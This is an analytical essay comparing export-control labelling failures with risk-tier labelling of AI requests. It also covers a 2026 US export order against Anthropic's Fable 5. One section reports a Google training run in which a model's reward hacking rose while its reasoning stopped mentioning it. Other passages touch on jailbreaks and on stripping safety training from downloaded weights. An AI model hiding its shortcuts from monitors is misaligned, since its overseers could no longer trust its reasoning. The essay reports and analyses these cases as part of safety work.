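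Those targeted reviews find more errors, but they can't give an overall error rate unless the designer also samples the rest. Suppose there are 100,000 low-tier labels, of which 5,000 fell just below the threshold. If 8% of those and 0.2% of the others are wrong, there are 590 errors. A random sample of 300 labels would contain about two of them. A sample of 200 from the borderline group and 100 from the rest would contain about 16, and the designer could still estimate the total by multiplying each group's error rate by its size. Reviewing only the borderline group would miss confident mistakes, because a risky task that the classifier scored as clearly safe is not near the threshold.

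When a review finds an error, the next step is to look for its cause. One person's slip may affect only one label. But if the cause is a misread rule or an outdated statement, the designer should search for every label that depended on it, including labels no longer in use.

### Paying people to own up

Officials can't check every exporter, so they offer lower penalties to companies that report their own violations. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) cites Bosch's reduced penalty as evidence that disclosure and cooperation bring tangible benefits.

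Prosecutors went further. Best, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ's National Security Division Issues Its First Corporate Declination*, explain that under a March 2026 policy the Department of Justice will decline to prosecute a company that voluntarily discloses its misconduct, cooperates fully and fixes the problem promptly, provided there are no aggravating circumstances. The company must still give up its profits from the misconduct. Previously, the National Security Division offered such a company only a presumption of a non-prosecution agreement. Bosch disclosed while its own investigation was still under way, before it knew how serious the misconduct was.

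Whether the discount is large enough depends on what the company expects to happen if it says nothing. Let D be what it pays after disclosing, C what it pays if officials find the violation without its help, and p the chance that they do. Disclosure costs less when

p > D ÷ C

Bosch paid $36.2 million. If the penalty without disclosure had been the full value of the goods, $72.4 million, disclosing would have been cheaper only when the chance of discovery was above 50%. At the maximum penalty, twice the value of the goods, that threshold falls to 25%. A company that estimated its chance of discovery at 10% would have had no financial reason to disclose.

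A company that finds its mistake and keeps selling does so knowingly, which can turn a civil violation into a crime. Best and colleagues point out that, under BIS's rules, deliberately choosing not to disclose a significant apparent violation also counts against the company. Staying silent therefore suits a company that is willing to stop the sales without explaining why and risk being found out.

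RTX is a harder case for the policy. It disclosed every violation, cooperated, and still received a $200 million penalty. A lawyer might well cite that figure to a company that has just found an old classification error, and if enough lawyers do, fewer companies will disclose. The State Department had reasons to be severe, since some of the data had gone to China and Russia, and both Raytheon and United Technologies had reached earlier settlements over similar failures. Officials also can't waive the penalty for every disclosure, because a company could then label carelessly for years and confess when it suited. But officials most want to hear from companies with long-standing errors, and those companies also face the largest penalties.

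The discount also rewards companies for disclosing wrong labels but not for looking for them. A company that never audits its labels has nothing to disclose, and it can't be accused of hiding what it doesn't know. In 2023, when an employee who managed contracts at Bosch's sensor business forwarded correct advice to senior managers, the easiest course for them was not to pursue it. Audits that don't depend on the company's willingness to look, such as the external one in RTX's settlement, would address this better than a bigger discount.

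AI services can apply the same idea to operators. A service could let an operator correct an outdated description of its customers without penalty if the operator reports it before anyone asks, and could temporarily withdraw looser safeguards from an operator it catches. Individual users, however, often have an incentive to hide the truth at present. A user who asks for attack code and mentions halfway through the conversation that she doesn't yet have her client's permission will probably be refused, and next time she won't mention it. The service still has to refuse her the code, but it can at least avoid marking her account as suspicious for telling the truth.

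### A model that stopped mentioning its shortcuts

AI models sometimes reveal their own misconduct too, in the reasoning they write before answering. One example is reward hacking, where a model satisfies its grader without doing the task properly. A model that has found a way to do this may describe it plainly in its reasoning, which is one of the easiest places to catch it.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) estimates what happens when training puts direct pressure on that reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Google analysed a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. Over the course of training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose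 from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% is a fair measure of the rise in hacking, then for every 1,000 hacks at the start there were 1,260 at the end. The number the model mentioned would have fallen by a tenth, from 888 to about 801, while the number it didn't mention would have risen from 112 to about 459. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have reported a modest improvement, and someone who counted suspicious words would have reported a large one, even though the model was cheating more.

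In a comparable run that served as a rough control, Google removed the written reasoning from view, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training. The pressure on the reasoning is therefore probably why the model stopped mentioning hacking in the other run, although two runs of a small experiment can't establish how large the effect would be in another model.

Google's result partly resembles corporate disclosure. In both cases, it matters whether the penalty attaches to the conduct or to the admission. BIS penalises the sale and reduces the penalty if the company reports it. In Google's run, training apparently penalised describing a shortcut more than taking it silently. The resemblance is only partial because a company's lawyers weigh the consequences of confessing and then decide, whereas Google's figures can be explained without assuming that the model decided anything.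 Training strengthens whatever scores well, and once the grader can see the reasoning, leaving out the shortcut scores better.

The same risk applies to an agent that labels its own actions. If developers train it to avoid the label "destructive", they may get fewer destructive actions or the same actions labeled "routine". To tell which, they need evidence that the agent doesn't write, such as the commands it ran and the files that changed. Written reasoning may become less useful as evidence in any case. Cheng notes that nobody knew when Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, came out that it was unusually good at controlling what appears in its reasoning. Researchers found this later, when they built a test for that ability.

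### What AI providers keep and publish

AI companies look for wrong labels after their models have answered requests. Google lists monitoring after launch and action against accounts among its safeguards for Gemini 4 Argon, alongside safeguards that work while the model is answering. Anthropic and OpenAI review accounts, ban some of them, and have described individual cases of misuse in detail. For example, Anthropic investigated activity that its model had already carried out and found the attackers who posed as security testers in 2025.

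Such a review can only go back as far as the company's records. Under its 2025 privacy guidance, Anthropic could keep conversations its systems had flagged as violations for up to two years, and the safety scores for up to seven, but it generally deleted ordinary business traffic within 30 days. OpenAI's developer documentation gave the same 30 days for its abuse-monitoring logs. There is good reason for short retention, since most of those conversations are harmless and many are confidential. But it recreates RTX's problem, because the evidence of a dangerous request may be gone in a month if the classifier missed it, and errors can go on for much longer than that, as Bosch's did for four years.

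Keeping a small random sample of requests longer, under strict access rules, would preserve most of the privacy and some of the evidence. Customers would have to know about it, and some would object. The sample would exclude customers with zero data retention, so any error rate estimated from it would not cover their requests.

The published numbers have the same gap as the export record. Anthropic has released counts of the accounts it banned, the appeals it received and the bans it reversed. A rise in bans could mean more misuse, better detection or a stricter rule. Reversed bans give some idea of over-labelling, but only among people who appealed, and users have no reason to appeal when a service labels their requests as less risky than they are. No large provider seems to publish the most useful figure, which is the share of randomly chosen low-tier requests that a reviewer moved to a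 higher tier, along with the number reviewed.

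## Where AI requests differ from exports

Without published error rates, a designer using the export cases has to judge how far they apply to AI requests. The most basic difference is that the seller labels the product in most export cases, whereas the user describing an AI request is the customer. Her closest counterpart in the export cases is Hao Global, which lied to Lenovo to buy Nvidia chips. The long-running errors at Bosch and RTX are better evidence about AI providers and operators, which also have products to sell, staff to train and reputations to protect.

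### Why a user's label deserves less trust

An exporter has an address and goods that officials can inspect, while many AI users are nearly anonymous and can easily replace a closed account. Providers often don't know even basic facts about them. After the June 2026 order against Anthropic, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to evaluate whether they needed controls on users' nationality, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anonymity is a strong reason not to let a stranger's statement lower a task's risk tier. It matters less when the requester is a business with a contract and an approval it wants to keep.

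Users can also try again within seconds. Suppose a service wrongly accepts 5% of false explanations, and each attempt is independent. A user who tries 20 versions has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. If the service stops her after five attempts, her chance falls to 23%, though she can open another account and continue. Real attempts aren't independent, since a classifier that catches one version will probably catch a close copy. Still, an exporter can't easily test 20 explanations on BIS, which takes two months on average to answer a licence application.

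A provider can't take back an answer, such as exploit code, once the user has read it. With exported hardware, officials can sometimes seize the goods, and a machine may need spare parts from its maker. Exported information is as hard to take back as an AI answer, and RTX could not recall the circuit board data it had sent to China. Irreversibility therefore counts against self-labelling in AI mainly when AI requests are compared with hardware exports.

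Speed matters more for AI requests than for exports. In a chat, the service has seconds to decide, so it has to either check users in advance, as trusted access programmes do, or decide without checking them. Longer jobs allow more time for checks. A user who gives an agent six hours of work can probably wait 20 minutes for somebody to confirm that she has permission.

### What a provider can see and undo

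BIS never sees most exports before they leave, whereas an AI service reads every request in full. It can compare a user's stated purpose with their files and earlier questions and detect inconsistencies. This is the best reason to think AI services can manage with less reliable user labels. The advantage is limited to a single service, because a user can split a task between two companies and neither will see all of it.

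A provider could also keep a record of every label, but customers often don't want it to. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it could investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes this as a change that "carries real costs for us with customers".

Correcting a rule is much easier for an AI provider. In June, Anthropic trained a new classifier in less than three weeks and applied it to every Fable 5 user when the model returned. Bosch would have had to find everyone relying on its mistaken email. But central control also concentrates mistakes. If 1,000 exporters each have a 1% chance of misreading a new rule, about ten will probably get it wrong. If one provider has the same 1% chance, it will usually label everything correctly, but one time in a hundred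 it will mislabel every request the rule covers. Central control is therefore an advantage for AI services only if they test a rule before applying it to everyone and can quickly reverse it.

AI services have a clearer advantage in being able to stop midway. Applied Materials completed 54 shipments to SMIC in 15 months, whereas an AI service can reassess an agent's job at every step and stop when the nature of the job changes. The user still keeps whatever the agent has already produced. A designer can reduce the harm from this by scheduling checks before the dangerous steps, so that an agent may study a flaw but needs a new decision before writing code to exploit it.

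### The provider's own interest

All these advantages depend on the provider wanting to use them. A low risk tier keeps customers, while a high one limits the provider's liability and embarrassment, and either interest can distort the label. As with holding a disputed item, the probability of danger that justifies blocking a request depends on how bad a mistaken block is compared with a missed danger.

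The provider and the public put different values on those costs. Suppose a mistaken block costs the user $20 and a successful attack costs its victims $100,000. The service should then block any request with more than about a 1 in 5,000 chance of being dangerous. If the provider itself loses only $1 of business from a mistaken block and $1,000 from a missed attack, it will prefer a threshold of about 1 in 1,000 and will answer some requests it should have blocked. If a missed attack could close its best product and cost it $1 million, the threshold it prefers falls to about 1 in 1,000,000, and it will block far too much. These invented figures show that a provider may block too little or too much depending on its own losses, even if the requests stay the same.

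The provider may also influence how others judge its failures. After the June suspension, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A jailbreak scores zero if it gives an attacker nothing beyond what existing tools, including other public models, provide. Anthropic says that several weaker models could match the June findings, so those findings would presumably score zero.

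This rule makes sense because blocking something that anyone can get elsewhere does little good. But it also lowers the severity of a task whenever a rival releases a less restricted model. If every developer measures itself against the others, the whole industry can become more permissive without any company failing its own test.

### The order of 12 June

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department required an export licence for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after Anthropic released them. The government had just learned of the weakness that Amazon researchers found in Fable 5's safeguards.

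Accounts of the hours before the order differ. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an administration official says the government spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic describes a 1 pm call that gave the company 90 minutes to do so but no details of the threat. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic's chief executive had declined to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic says the order arrived at 5:21 pm. By about 10 pm, users had lost access to Fable 5.

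Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. BIS had used the same method with Applied Materials in 2020. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds: a power in the Export Control Reform Act to set interim controls on emerging technology, and a regulation, § 744.22(b), about items that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might obtain.

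The licence requirement extended beyond those countries to every foreign person worldwide, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that such letters are common in the chip trade but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

It was also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. BIS had said in three advisory opinions, issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely was not an export if the technology itself was not transferred. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* describes how a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, then dropped the case when access returned. The case ended without a court ruling on the question.

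Commerce removed the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Mythos 5 no longer needed a licence for named organisations, after his department had evaluated what he called "diversion risks", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

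techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* carries a Reuters account of the second letter. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to

- look for and address security risks in the models;
- work with the government on protocols for these and future models;
- report any malicious activity to the government.

He reserved the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

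Under the order, Anthropic had to classify each user by nationality. It couldn't check nationality, so it treated everyone as foreign, including all its American customers. Asking users to declare their nationality by ticking a box would have kept them online, but one false declaration might have exposed Anthropic to the civil and criminal penalties that Lutnick threatened. The eventual remedy was a new classifier that assesses each request, regardless of the user's nationality or country.

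### Who checks the provider

A government that can shut down a model within hours can clearly discipline a provider, but it also needs a consistent way to decide when to do so. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had preceded the letter and that none was required. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress had already asked Lutnick what criteria he had applied and whether officials had tested other companies' models by the same standard.

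The threat of export controls may also serve purposes other than accurate classification. In October Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, endorsed export controls as a way to deal with AI companies that don't cooperate with the government (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). If a company's cooperation affects whether its model is restricted, a restriction is weaker evidence of the model's risk.

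Regular checks remain mostly voluntary. A 2 June executive order told agencies to set up a framework that lets developers show the government a model up to 30 days before release. Anthropic has since promised officials expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards. It reports that CAISI researchers tested its old and new classifiers and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

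In October the White House created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to carry out an accord with six frontier developers. According to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, the task force may let industry leaders set up their own organisation for safety and security standards. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026) that self-regulation can work, but that safety and public trust also require government involvement. An industry body could catch a careless member, but it would be less likely to object to a lenient threshold that all its members preferred.

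Chip exports are checked more strictly. A January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security requires a qualified outside laboratory to review every covered shipment and confirm the technical capabilities that the exporter described in its licence application. An outside evaluator could similarly send an AI service a set of requests with known tiers and compare the responses with the service's published policy. This would test whether the service follows its policy, but someone would still have to judge whether the policy was sensible and review a sample of real traffic for requests that the test set didn't anticipate.

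### Models that anyone can download

None of this works once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A developer that hosts a model can watch for misuse, close accounts and update the safeguards. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that it can do none of these things with a downloaded copy. Anyone who has the weights can also remove the safety training. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers did this to a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 of computing. Llama 2 is an old model, but people can alter the weights of newer models in the same way if they hold a copy.

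The user of a downloaded model is both the requester and the only possible enforcer, so she can proceed with a request even after labeling it "prohibited". The developer can therefore apply a tier only before release, and only to the model as a whole. Toh and Jain would allow open weights for less capable systems and keep the most capable ones behind controlled access. They would also let a system's abilities override its declared purpose, so calling a powerful model educational wouldn't lower its tier. But when weights are private, researchers can't inspect the model independently, and users can't run it on confidential data without sending that data to a provider.

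In January 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which created an export control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the framework, and BIS formally removed the entry for model weights from the control list on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. A developer classifying its model now has no entry written for model weights to check it against.

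Downloadable models also limit what a hosted service can achieve by blocking requests. If a free model gives an equally useful answer, blocking the request inconveniences honest users, while the attacker switches to the free model. Strict labels are most valuable for tasks that only the hosted model can do.

### Is the export record too gloomy or too kind?

An optimist about AI services could argue that export control deals with goods that leave the seller, while an AI provider keeps its model and sends out only answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes the legal version of this argument. It compares prompting a model to using cloud computing, which BIS has treated as a service, because the user never sees the model's weights or source code. The essay is about the limits of the law, but the same fact matters for risk labels. A provider can watch what happens after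 a wrong label and change its decision, which a company that has already shipped its sensors to Huawei can't do. On this view, wrong labels on AI requests can be easier to correct than the export record suggests.

Bosch's suppliers had told it what it needed to know, but it ignored the information. A provider with complete records could do the same, so the case weakens the optimistic view.

Export law is also starting to deal with continuing services. The November 2026 rule requires a licence for advanced chips if the seller knows that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold is equivalent to about 2,400 Nvidia A100 chips. The requirement also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after the chips arrive, so the label can change long after delivery.

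The same export cases can support a pessimistic argument. The exporters had published rules, specialist staff, weeks or months to decide, and the prospect of large fines, yet some kept wrong labels for years. An anonymous user has seconds to decide, no training and almost nothing to lose, so the user's label should be even less reliable. No prominent author seems to have made quite this argument about users. Toh and Jain make a related point about developers, whose self-assigned tiers they consider fast but unverified. In *The Once And Future Fable #2*, the blogger thezvi doubted that Anthropic was wrong in June, but expects that a company will someday call its model fine and be "very, very wrong".

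The pessimist's argument is persuasive for requests where a lower tier unlocks something valuable. It has little bearing on the great majority of requests, where users gain nothing from a false label. The optimist is right that a provider can correct errors faster, if it looks for them. Together, the arguments suggest that false labels are easier for a determined user to give, and quicker for a willing provider to fix, than the export cases indicate.

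### Which lessons need a penalty

Several lessons from the export cases apply only when officials can fine or prosecute someone. Officials can apply export law to an AI provider, as they did in June, but they rarely apply it to a user who typed a false statement.

| Lesson from exports | Does it depend on legal penalties? |
|---|---|
| Reward companies that report their own wrong labels | Yes. There must be a penalty to reduce, although a contract with an operator can supply one. |
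| Punish the false statement itself | Yes, unless the liar has something else to lose, such as an approval that took effort to get. |
| Keep a disputed item in the higher tier | For exporters, largely. An AI service can simply withhold the answer. |
| Base tiers on facts that the labeller can see | No. |
| Recheck old clearances when a rule or a fact changes | No, but a company that profits from the old label may need pressure to look. |
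| Keep comparable records for every tier | No, but customers' wish for privacy limits it. |
| Review random labels | Not for measuring errors. To deter lying, a review needs a consequence. |

A law that penalises AI providers only for missed dangers would probably produce more mistaken blocks than the same penalty produces in the export trade. An overcautious exporter loses its own sale, whereas much of the harm from over-labelling AI requests falls on users. A regulator could counter this by requiring providers to publish both error rates, measured on the same random sample of requests.
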